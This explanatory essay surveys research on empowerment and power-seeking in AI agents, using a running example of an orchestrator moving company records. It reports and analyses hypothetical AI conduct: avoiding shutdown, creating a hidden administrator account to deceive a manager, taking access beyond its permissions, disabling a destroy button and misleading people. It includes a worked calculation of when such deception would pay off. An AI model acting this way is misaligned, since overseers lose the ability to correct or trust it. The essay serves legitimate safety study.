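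Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 125 agents that normally turn to match their neighbours until all head the same way. When each agent maximised control over its own heading, the flock settled into two streams moving in opposite directions. Earlier researchers had found that agents trying to keep as many different future views open as possible aligned and stayed together as a flock. Shah and colleagues stress that the choice of sensor matters, so one simulated group's behaviour is a poor guide to how another group with a similar objective would behave.

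### Estimates for language-model agents

A language-model agent reads and writes text, so nobody can list all its possible actions or the states they lead to. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use records of what agents did to estimate a related quantity, "effective empowerment". This is the mutual information between an agent's current action and a later state, given the current state and the way the agent actually behaves. Unlike standard empowerment, it is not maximized over all ways of behaving, so it depends on the agent's skill.

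To estimate empowerment, Song and colleagues trained neural networks to score how well a later observation fits the current one, with and without knowledge of the agent's action. The average gap between the two scores indicates how much the action affected the later observation. In two small text games where they could also calculate empowerment directly, the estimates ranked states much as the true values did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94.

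Effective empowerment can fall even when the environment stays the same. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, an agent's effective empowerment in a grid game dropped from 0.19 bits to 0.01, although the agent had the same moves available.

The estimate was proposed as a way to measure general ability without writing test questions, but the results are mixed. On three of four simulated websites from the benchmark WebArena, agents with higher estimates earned higher scores, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relation, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices, not navigating the site. With all four sites combined, the correlation was only 0.39.

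Some high empowerment estimates came from activity unrelated to the task. Qwen2.5-32B left the simulated Reddit for real external websites in 40% of its attempts, which raised its estimate even though it failed the tasks. In a retail customer service test, small models invented invalid tool calls, and the variety of resulting error messages counted as influence.

The result most relevant to an orchestrator's access comes from a website where agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. A true value can't be negative, so the second figure gives some idea of the method's error. Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps in the score to detect agents that gain control over a system, without listing every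 dangerous action in advance.

In this test, logging in was part of the task. The estimate would presumably also jump if the orchestrator typed a forgotten password into the payroll server, because that login would let it do just as much. A monitor that relied on the estimate would flag both logins and need a record of the agent's permissions to tell them apart.

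## Why open-ended goals give agents a reason to gain power

An agent that maximises its own empowerment collects control because its objective rewards control. If the instrumental convergence thesis from the first section is right, control is also useful for many goals that don't mention it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that many intelligent agents would therefore probably pursue such widely useful means. For an orchestrator with an open-ended instruction, the argument has four premises:

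1. The instruction leaves open what counts as done and what the agent must leave alone.
2. Many ways of satisfying it need the same resources, the same access and an agent that is still running.
3. A capable planner finds this out and adds sub-plans to secure them.
4. Other people lose what the agent takes or changes.

### The premises in the server move

The instruction "Make sure our data is always safe" has no end point and doesn't say what the agent should leave alone. "All records readable on the new server, nothing else changed" specifies both, at least as written. Many ordinary instructions fall in between, such as "Move the records by Friday," which has an end but doesn't list what to leave alone.

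Whether the ways of keeping data safe share their needs is something we can check:

| Way of keeping the data safe | Extra storage | Administrator rights | Orchestrator still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy everything to a second site each night | yes | no | yes |
| Remove malicious software from all forty machines | no | yes | yes |
| Stop staff from deleting files | no | yes | no |
| Lock one copy in a bank vault | yes | no | no |

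No method needs everything in the three columns, but each column helps with two of the four methods, so an orchestrator that hasn't chosen a method has some use for all three. The premise is weaker if the company would accept the vault, which needs no administrator rights and no running agent. For the bounded move, the orchestrator needs rights to two servers until Friday, and rights to the other thirty-eight machines wouldn't help.

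The orchestrator also has to notice that its goal depends on keeping its access and staying switched on. It may never consider this when planning a single night's backup, but if it looks for what could interrupt the backups over the next year, it will soon find that its password could expire or that someone could switch it off. It can then add a sub-plan to prevent either, just as it added one to convert the garbled names. Whether it would do so is the most disputed part of the argument, because such a sub-plan can be useful without being worth the effort.

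What others lose depends on what the agent takes. If the orchestrator fills the payroll server's disk, payroll can't use that space. If the orchestrator creates a second administrator account, the manager's account still works, but the manager can no longer end the orchestrator's access by changing one password.

An agent may take things even from people it cares about. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares showed this in 2015 with a toy universe, which Thorstad (2024) describes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The universe has several regions, each full of bits. The agent can burn a usable bit in any region to get one unit of energy, and use one unit to restore a spent bit anywhere. It values the total number of usable bits, weighted by region. Suppose customer records have a weight of 1 and payroll has 0.9. Burning a payroll bit to restore one in customer records gains 0.1, so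 the agent strips payroll bare as long as customer records have spent bits left to restore, even though it cares about payroll 90% as much.

Thorstad replies that the designers choose the weights and could give a large one to the region where people live. The result also depends on using a plain weighted sum. For instance, if payroll's last bits were worth more than its first, the agent would stop partway.

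### A formal measure of power

Marvin Minsky once imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines whether such worries come from the structure of the agent's situation or from imagining machines as people. The paper uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states by choosing actions, and each state carries a reward. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1.

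Let V*(s) be the most discounted reward that the agent can expect to collect starting from state s. Turner and colleagues define

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward of the starting state and E is the average over a range of possible reward functions. In effect, POWER is how well the agent could do, on average, if it might turn out to have any of many goals. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a total into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

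Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A switched-off orchestrator stays in one state forever and, if that state's reward is R, collects R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R leaves Rγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives R, so its POWER is the average of R, or 1/2. If it could instead move at once to whichever of N states had the highest reward and stay there, its POWER would be the average of the largest of N draws, N/(N + 1).

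In the previous section, rights to two machines let the orchestrator reach 16 combinations of machine states, and rights to forty let it reach about 10²⁴. If the agent ignores how long it takes to reach them, its POWER is 16/17, or about 0.94, with two machines and almost exactly 1 with forty. Empowerment rises from 4 bits to 80, but POWER rises by only about 0.06, because the best of 16 random outcomes is usually already quite good.

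The result is different for a goal that is harder to satisfy. Suppose each combination has a one-in-a-million chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. POWER is then 0.000016 with two machines and still almost 1 with forty. Wide access is therefore worth much more to an agent when very few outcomes satisfy its goal than when most do.

POWER can mislead because it assumes the agent acts perfectly. It would treat a lottery player as able to win tomorrow's draw, because some choice of numbers will win, even though the player doesn't know which. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version that uses only the plans the agent knows. Their example has five final outcomes, two of them very hard to find. With rewards drawn as above, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2, one that has learned to reach three outcomes has 3/4, and one that can reach all five has 5/6.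 An agent can therefore gain power just by learning more about its surroundings.

### What "most reward functions" means

Suppose that on Friday evening the orchestrator can either let the manager switch it off, which leads to one final outcome, A, or stay on and choose among three others, B, C and D.

```
switched off  →  A
stays on      →  B, C or D
```

If the four values are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best. The best outcome is therefore B, C or D with probability 3/4, and in those cases the orchestrator prefers to stay on. If staying on could lead to 999 outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 99.9%.

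Turner and colleagues count the ways values can be reassigned to outcomes, so they don't need to assume the values are random. Suppose the orchestrator values A at 10, B at 3, C at 2 and D at 1, so it prefers being switched off. These four numbers can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. A gets the 10 in six of them, and B, C or D gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call the set of these 24 assignments an orbit. When they write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the alternative.

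The proof relies on symmetry. If we swap the values of A and B, any reward function that favours A becomes one that favours B, so each reward function that favours A is matched by at least one that favours staying on. This works whenever we can relabel the states in the smaller set of options to get part of the larger set. Full symmetry is hard to satisfy in practice because it must also cover everything that happens on the way. For agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time, only the states where they end up matter, so a looser symmetry is enough.

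This looser result applies to shutdown, which such models usually represent as a single state that the agent can't leave. If the agent can settle in at least two other states, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where a step to the left means death and every other direction leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions favour avoiding that step, although hardly any of them resemble the game's actual score.

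Even in this mathematical model, more power isn't always better. In one small environment, one route keeps three final states open, while another leads more directly to two of them. The first route has more POWER (3/4 versus 2/3), but the direct route is the best choice with probability 2/3. An agent that already knows which state it wants may take longer to reach it by keeping more options open.

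### Agents that settle for good enough

Few real planners find the best plan. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) replaces the assumption of perfect planning with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision rule takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and returns a choice. The rule is retargetable from A to B if changing the parameter can change its choice from A to B. For example, a rule might take a number from 1 to 6 and pick A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. This rule is retargetable even though it doesn't maximise anything, and five of its six settings produce B. A rule that always picks A is not retargetable.

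A satisficer, which accepts any outcome above some threshold, is also retargetable. Suppose the threshold in the example above is 2.5, so only the outcomes worth 10 and 3 are acceptable, and the satisficer chooses between them at random. A receives one of these values in 12 of the 24 reassignments, and in those cases the satisficer chooses A half the time. Overall, it chooses A a quarter of the time and stays on three quarters of the time, as the maximiser does. The same is true of an agent that minimises value, or one that takes the best of a few randomly drawn outcomes. All of these rules depend on the outcomes' values and not their labels, so reassigning the values changes which outcome the agent tends to choose.

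This fits the first section's point that a threshold removes the reason for excess without forbidding it. The satisficer in the theorem is as likely to choose an acceptable plan that takes control of forty machines as one that runs a single test. An orchestrator that looks first at short plans that use few resources, and takes the first acceptable one, is biased towards small plans whatever its values are, which makes it more like the stubborn rule. So the order of the search produces much of the restraint that people might credit to the threshold.

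The argument also depends on these rules choosing among outcomes. If Pac-Man moves at random, a ghost soon eats him. If he picks a final state at random and heads for it, he usually has to survive for a long time first. An agent that imitates human administrators has a different bias, toward what administrators tend to do, and they rarely take control of the payroll server.

Turner (2022) adds in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the more power there is to gain, the larger the share of parameter settings that lead an agent to seek it.

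### What the theorems do not show

Thorstad's main complaint is that people often fail to distinguish the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one.

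Joe Carlsmith's argument, which Thorstad examines, depends on much more than some pursuit of power. It claims that powerful planning systems will become possible, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. It then claims that some of the unsafe systems will seek power over people, that the problem will grow until humanity is permanently disempowered, and that this would be a catastrophe. A theorem about keeping options open supports only part of one step. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use nation-states to illustrate that seeking power is not enough for catastrophe, since states seek power but don't usually obliterate every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to people elsewhere.

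Turner and colleagues say their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. In his thesis, Turner goes further and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. That prediction draws on the theorems and on a good deal of judgement about what such an AI could do.

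Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions as if nobody had designed them. Suppose a decent person could help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning that person's values would favour one of the three cruel options, but this is no reason to expect decent people to choose one. Likewise, most cars that leave a factory work, even though most arrangements of their parts wouldn't. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards. They reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking, but the theorems can't show how hard it is.

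In his most interesting objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 1,000 states in which the agent counts sheep, and the outside world offers three final outcomes. By the earlier reasoning, the best outcome lies in Dreamland with probability 1,000/1,003, or 99.7%. Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If agents would prefer Dreamland, designers have an easy way to keep them harmless. If agents would see that its states are much alike, counting states is a poor guide to what they will do, in the shutdown case as well.

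I think agents would probably see that the states are alike. If all 1,000 have the same value, they count as one outcome, and the chance that Dreamland is best falls from 99.7% to 25%. But the same reasoning still supports part of the original claim, because a running orchestrator can change things that goals are often about, such as whether records survive, while one counting sheep can't. However, this reply depends on an assumption about what agents care about, and the theorems were meant to avoid such assumptions.

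Other philosophers have reached similarly mixed conclusions. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he adds that the claim may be of little use for predicting what agents will do, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. It is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that agents with randomly selected desires would tend to leave less to chance and to preserve their own desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that these agents would tend to preserve their options, but argues that disempowering people may not help them do so, since it would leave them fewer others to interact with.

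### From possible goals to trained ones

Developers train agents on particular tasks, not on randomly chosen reward functions, so it matters which goals that training produces. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training could strengthen unwanted goals. A system with a broad, unwanted goal would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. Its good behaviour would earn high reward, which would reinforce the unwanted goal. This was a prediction about future systems, and it assumes that such a goal has already formed.

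*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) addresses the gap more formally by considering a trained agent in a situation its training never covered. Many reward functions fit the training data equally well but assign different rewards in the new situation. For example, if nobody switched off the orchestrator or left it running unattended during training, we can't tell from its training scores how it values either outcome.

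With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives at every step is worth 100 times a single one. The shutdown reward arrives only once. If we swap the two rewards, we get:

| Shutdown, once | Running unattended, per step | Running, in total | Choice | Choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 100 | shut down | keep running |
| 3 | 5 | 500 | keep running | keep running |

The swap turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours running, but often doesn't do the reverse. It leaves every training score unchanged, so the training data can't rule out the goal that favours running.

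That result covers which goals fit the data, but not which of them training would produce. Training might favour some for reasons that no reward score captures. Developers can also include shutdowns in training, and the two goals would then score differently, at least in situations that resemble those used in training.

### When seeking power would be rational

An agent with an unwanted goal has reason to seek power only if several other conditions hold. It must be able to make plans, act on them, and stick to them long enough to finish. It must also consider plans for gaining power. Its goal must concern results in the world, over a period long enough for the agent to gain power and then use it. An agent that wants one file copied within five minutes has no use for a month-long campaign for administrator rights.

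After that, it is a matter of costs and benefits. Suppose the orchestrator cares only about the probability that the data stays safe for a year, and it is considering whether to create a hidden account. Let S be that probability if the attempt succeeds and F if the manager catches it and removes the orchestrator. B is the probability under the best plan that stays within its permissions, and I is how strongly the orchestrator objects to deceiving the manager. If p is the chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile when

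p × S + (1 − p) × F − I > B, or p > (B + I − F) / (S − F).

With S = 0.99 and F = 0.90, the chance of success must exceed these values:

| Situation | B | I | Required chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current access works well | 0.97 | 0 | 78% |
| The manager also provides a backup disk on request | 0.98 | 0 | 89% |
| Current access works well, and the orchestrator dislikes deceiving | 0.97 | 0.02 | never worthwhile |
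| Current access works badly | 0.91 | 0 | 11% |

The account offers so little here that even a mild objection to deceit is enough to rule it out. Asking for what it needs can also be a better plan for the agent than taking it, and more so if the manager grants reasonable requests.

The same calculation restrains the orchestrator from the first section, which kept testing the records because its probability of success never reached 1. Raising that probability from 0.999 to 0.9999 gains 0.0009. If seizing another machine for the test carries a 1% risk that someone shuts the orchestrator down before the move is finished, the expected loss is about 0.01, more than ten times the gain. An agent that keeps trying to become more certain of success therefore has a reason to seek power only if doing so carries almost no risk.

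Classic arguments about AI takeover tend to assume that it is. They describe a system so capable that p is almost 1, with so many routes to success that it can find one its objections don't cover. For example, an orchestrator that objects to creating hidden accounts might not object to starting a sub-agent that creates one. For such a system, F hardly matters, I is close to zero, and the slightest advantage of S over B decides the question. The argument seems fairly convincing to me in that case. For a less capable system, the answer depends on its goal, its objections and the chance of getting caught.

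### Harm without any search for power

An open-ended goal can do damage when the agent gathers power and through the side effects of its actions. People often confuse these problems, but Turner treats them separately in his thesis. He gives small-scale examples of side effects. A robot crossing a room kicks a credit card under the fridge because nobody thought to penalise that. A factory robot breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward, and correcting the reward afterwards doesn't mend the equipment. He also cites a warning by Amodei and colleagues that an agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task if its objective leaves everything else out.

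Such harm can occur without any of the conditions in the previous subsection. Suppose the orchestrator copies the records at full speed during office hours, and the company's phones, which share the network, stop working for three hours. It copies at full speed because faster copying scores slightly better and the score doesn't include the effect on the phones, not because it is trying to gain more access or keep itself running longer.

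| Action | Effect on the agent's power | What others lose |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a hidden administrator account | increases it | the manager's ability to end its access |
| Fills the payroll server's disk with backups | increases it | payroll's room to store files |
| Copies at full speed in office hours | none | three hours of phone service |
| Deletes the old copy | reduces it | the month's invoices |

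Keeping options open can reduce one of the two dangers while increasing the other. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents would tend not to smash a vase right away, because a broken vase leaves them fewer options. An orchestrator that kept its options open would likewise keep the old copy, so the invoices would go out, but it would also keep the administrator password.

A remedy for one danger may therefore do little about the other. Limiting the orchestrator to two servers prevents it from filling payroll's disk, but the orchestrator still needs the network to copy anything. A Friday deadline removes most of its reason to create a hidden account, but gives it more reason to copy at full speed.

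## Helping people by increasing their options

An agent that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to gain as much control as it can. Some researchers propose that an assistant should instead maximise the empowerment of the person it works for. In the server move, the orchestrator would judge each plan by how much the IT manager could do afterwards.

### Why options might be enough

The main advantage of increasing people's options is that the assistant doesn't have to find out what they want. People often can't state their goals, and they change their minds. An assistant that guesses wrong and pursues its guess single-mindedly can do a lot of harm. But if money, health and information help with nearly any goal, an assistant can provide them without guessing. This is an application of instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, which gives AI systems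 a reason to seek power and also makes it useful to give to people.

The boldest advocates argue that a safe AI would need hardly any aim besides increasing people's options. They say a capable system will have to model itself and other people anyway, so making it maximise people's prospects of control instead of its own would be a small design change. Such a system would give people access to resources and keep them alive, because dead people have no influence. The advocates admit that a pure empowerment maximiser would advise against an expensive dinner, because the dinner uses up money and leaves the diner with fewer options. They would therefore have the system learn people's short-term preferences and use empowerment only for the long term.

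Early experiments show that increasing an agent's options can help it, but can also keep it from its goal. In 2022 Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues had an assistant increase the choices open to another simulated agent. The assistant opened a door for that agent without knowing the agent's reward. It also stepped aside to let the agent reach a reward at the end of a tunnel, but only when it planned far enough ahead. Otherwise it blocked the tunnel, because an agent inside a tunnel has few places to go. Yuqing Du and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2020 with a copilot for a simulated lunar lander. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, since landing reduces what the craft can do next.

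Defenders reply that hovering looks good only over a short horizon. A craft with limited fuel will crash if it never lands, and its crew can do more after a safe landing. That seems right for the lander, but the reply doesn't address choices that permanently remove options. When the IT manager deletes the old copy of the records, nobody can restore from it again. An assistant that values options would resist the deletion, whatever the manager's reasons, unless the freed disk space opened up more options than the old copy did.

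### What happens to bystanders

The proposal also leaves out everyone except the user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how an assistant devoted to one person affects someone nearby. Their simulated world is a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each take the shortest path to a goal square, score a point on arrival and get a new goal at random. The user starts hemmed in by boxes, so the assistant has something to do.

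The assistant learned by trial and error over episodes of 50 steps. Its reward at each step was an estimate of the user's empowerment, meaning how many bits of information the user's next action gives about the user's position three steps later, if everyone otherwise moves at random. The assistant didn't know either person's goal, and its reward didn't include the bystander's empowerment. For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained other assistants to act on the user's inferred goal.

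They measured the bystander's loss as

D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant),

where J is the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting slightly less. If the bystander totals 30 bits beside an assistant that acts at random and 24 beside the trained one, D is 6. Whenever D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant.

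| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that disempowerment is a general phenomenon, but most of these figures are hard to interpret alone. The definition counts any drop, so an assistant that affected the bystander at random would score about 50%. The differences between the columns are more informative. In the last two rows, changing the objective on the same layouts changed the rate by far more than chance would explain.

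The 96% probably arises because an assistant that knows where the user is heading treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. An assistant trained on empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it has less reason to freeze anyone. This explanation is the researchers' hypothesis. The random assistant in the 27% comparison presumably also freezes the bystander sometimes, which makes the trained one look better. The 27% therefore doesn't show that the ability to freeze people is harmless when the objective is right.

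Recordings of the worst layouts show how an assistant can harm a bystander without aiming to. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stood on the bystander's goal square for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to get in. Another could have freed a bystander from a corner by moving one box, but the user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant left the box in place. The server move could cause similar harm. An orchestrator that reserves the network all week gives the IT manager more freedom to schedule the move but leaves the payroll clerk unable to send anything.

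Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which such losses must accumulate. Suppose that over an episode the trained assistant takes 20 more actions that help the user and harm the bystander than the random one would, and that each takes at least 0.1 bits from the bystander. The bystander then loses at least 2 bits, and ends up worse off unless the assistant's other effects return that much. The proof does little more than add up the losses, but it makes clear that the harm depends on what the assistant chooses, while a cramped environment only provides the opportunities.

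They tried only one remedy, having the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 further layouts, in which people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. The original assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer. The assistant would also have to know what every bystander is able to do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd, and someone would have to decide how much each person's empowerment should count.

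### Counting the goals a person can reach

A sum of empowerments still measures influence over the world, whether or not that influence is any use to the person. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose counting the goals a person could achieve. A year later they derived a revised version mostly from axioms, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Its measure of one person's power is

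I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over every goal g that the person might have. C(g) is roughly the probability that the person would reach g if they tried, with a small deduction for delay. It equals 1 if g is already true. Otherwise it is the average value of C one step later, multiplied by a discount such as 0.99. The assistant never estimates which goal the person actually has.

The exponent ζ gives reliable outcomes more weight, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes with certainty then has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can try for any of four outcomes, each with a 50% chance of success, has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. With an exponent of 1, both would have 1 bit.

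C also depends on a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes. Suppose an assistant offers a menu, and the person is e² (about 7.4) times as likely to pick the option they want as any other given option. They pick correctly 88% of the time with two options, 60% with six and 28% with twenty. Their power is 0.63, 1.09 and 0.65 bits respectively, so a menu of twenty is hardly better than a menu of two. Ordinary empowerment would rise from 1 bit with two options to 4.3 bits with twenty, because it assumes the best possible way of choosing.

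Allowing for mistakes also gives the assistant a reason to ask for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants a robot to do either A or B, but gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The robot decides in advance how many matching orders in a row it will require. If the orders conflict, the person starts again. In the server move, A could be deleting the old copy and B keeping it.

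With one order, the robot does the wrong thing 10% of the time. With two, both are right in 81% of attempts and both wrong in 1%, while the other 18% start again. The robot therefore almost always ends up doing the right thing, though a little later. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the formulas give these values:

| Matching orders required | C for each goal | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
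| 2 | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.82 bits |

The robot asks once for confirmation and then obeys. Asking for a third order would prevent few further mistakes, and the extra delay and restarts would outweigh that benefit. A robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would not ask at all, because its measure does not account for human error.

People can also plan better when they know what a robot will do. In the 2025 version, the robot models each person as expecting the worst action that the robot hasn't ruled out, which gives it a reason to make promises. An orchestrator that commits to a switch-over on Thursday night increases what the support staff can achieve, because they can tell customers when the records will be offline.

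### Dividing power among people

To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I),

where the sum runs over everyone affected and ξ sets how strongly the measure favours those with little power. The table uses ξ = 1 for two people who have 6 bits between them.

| IT manager | Payroll clerk | Sum | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 3 bits | 6 | 2.00 |
| 4 bits | 2 bits | 6 | 1.68 |
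| 5 bits | 1 bit | 6 | 0.91 |
| 6 bits | 0 bits | 6 | −0.02 |

An assistant that maximised the sum, as in the bystander experiment, would be indifferent between the four rows, whereas one that maximises P prefers the even split. With ξ = 1, no gain in power for one other person who also started with 1 bit can justify taking away the clerk's last bit. Raising two such people above 2 bits each can justify it, so the clerk's protection is strong but weaker than a right. With ξ = 2, at least four such people would have to gain power to outweigh the clerk's loss.

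The robot's full objective then looks ahead:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ × 2^(−η × P))^ρ].

The sum runs over future times t, and E averages over the ways the future might go. The discount γ makes the near future count for more. A larger η makes the robot avoid periods when people have very little power, even if they have a lot later. A larger ρ makes it avoid uncertainty about how things will turn out.

The robot then picks an action at random, with probabilities proportional to 2^(β × Q), where Q is the long-term power it expects from the action. It doesn't always take the best action because the formulas surely miss some aspects of power, and a robot that maximised them fully might sacrifice whatever they leave out. If β is 1 and one action is 3 bits better than the only alternative, the robot takes it 8 times out of 9. But if there are a hundred alternatives, each 3 bits worse, it takes the best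 action only 7% of the time. So how soft the maximisation can safely be depends on how many bad actions are available.

Some of the resulting incentives seem less welcome. In another example, a person has one button that pauses the robot and another that destroys it, and the robot can disable either. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects too many interruptions or the person depends heavily on its help. For most settings of the model, it disables the destroy button, because losing the robot's help would permanently reduce the person's power. Heitzig and Potham also expect such a robot to mislead people about one another's behaviour when false beliefs would help those people reach their goals. They say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise people's measured power.

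That defence relies on the measurement being right. If the company wants to remove the orchestrator because the orchestrator's estimates of people's power are badly wrong, those same estimates could lead it to resist removal. All these results come from small theoretical models, and the 2026 paper calls for independent attempts to break the approach. In 2025 the two researchers cautiously judged that the approach might be safer than giving an AI system a utility function to maximise directly, but nobody has yet tested this with a powerful system.

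### Influence without success

The earlier example with seven useless switches showed that a person can have a lot of empowerment and no way to reach any goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain the gap with an intermediate quantity, goal revelation. This is how many bits an observer could learn, by watching what happens, about which goal the person was pursuing. They prove that

```
floor set by goals reached  ≤  goal revelation  ≤  empowerment
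```

The right inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The left one holds because someone who reliably gets what they want also reveals what they wanted. Neither inequality holds in reverse. For example, the person with the switches can produce 512 different histories in three steps, which is 9 bits of empowerment, but their goal makes no difference to what happens, so revelation is 0.

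Revelation can also be high when the person always fails. Suppose the IT manager has four buttons, for copying, testing, restoring and deleting, and someone has rewired them so that each does the next one's job. When the manager wants a copy, the system runs a test, and when he wants a test, it restores an old version. An observer who knows the wiring can work out his goal every time, so revelation is 2 bits, the same as with correct wiring. But he never gets what he wants, at least until he learns to press a different button. An assistant that maximised revelation would rate the two panels equally, and so would one that maximised empowerment.

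To tell them apart, an assistant must know what would count as success for each goal, but not which goal the manager has today. For the human-power measure, it checks whether someone pursuing each possible goal would reach it, which requires a model of how people act when they want different things. Knowing the actual goal would let the assistant focus on it and stop keeping the others open. This is more efficient while the goal stays the same, but it leaves the person badly placed if the assistant has misread the goal or the person changes it. In the bystander experiment, the assistants trained on the user's goal also interfered most with the other person.

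The theory can also be used to monitor a system in use. An operator can estimate from records of past interactions how often people succeed at what they are trying to do, and how often they would succeed by chance. If the manager succeeds 90% of the time with four buttons, where chance would give 25%, revelation must be at least 1.37 bits. If an update lowers his success rate to 60%, this minimum falls to 0.40 bits. The operator would still have to find out what people were trying to do, perhaps by asking them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of their three measures would be a safe objective by itself.

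### Advice and manipulation

All these measures take the person's goals as given, or at least as the person's own. Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that they fail for this reason. We ordinarily call people empowered when they achieve what they freely want, and manipulated when their actions trace back to somebody else's will. Both ideas assume that a person's will has no prior causes, but people's desires do have causes, including what others tell them. An AI system that predicts people well enough would know how each thing it might say would change what they want, and would then have no use for the idea of respecting their free choice.

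He concludes that empowerment and related concepts probably can't be defined precisely enough for a designer to build them into a powerful AI and rely on them, because it is hard to separate good advice from manipulation. A rule against changing what people want would forbid some honest advice, since true facts can change a person's aims. If the AI were instead forbidden to care what people end up believing, it would be a poor teacher, because explaining something difficult means caring whether the listener understands.

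The human-power formula illustrates the problem because it counts every possible goal, regardless of which one the person holds. The orchestrator could tell the IT manager only true facts, but choose them so that he comes to want a much larger system with the orchestrator in charge. His measured power wouldn't fall as long as he could still reach all his other goals if he tried.

Defenders can fairly answer that the mathematics doesn't require an uncaused will. Empowerment depends on what would happen if a person's actions were different, which we can also work out for a thermostat. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the formula's best way of choosing actions as a device for scoring a situation, not a model of what the person will do. So the measure is still usable, but this answer doesn't establish which influences on a person's goals are acceptable.

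Some replies to Byrnes try to draw that line without relying on free will. One defines deception as giving someone false or partial information that leads them to act on mistaken beliefs, in a way that serves the deceiver. This covers lies and some misleading selections of facts, but not changes in what the person values. Another reply bases the line on whether people would endorse the process of change beforehand. Someone may refuse heroin because they know that trying it would make them want more, and could refuse a conversation with a manipulative AI for the same reason.

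A more practical answer is for the AI to describe anything it is doing that people might consider manipulative, ask about borderline cases, and let them judge. Byrnes worries that an AI with long-term aims of its own could gradually shift people's judgement until they approved of things they would once have rejected. Advocates of empowerment concede that an AI might sometimes find manipulation the best way to protect someone's long-term potential, as a parent might with a child, but say that every approach to AI safety faces this trade-off. If so, an assistant that maximises people's options needs a separate limit on how it may influence them.

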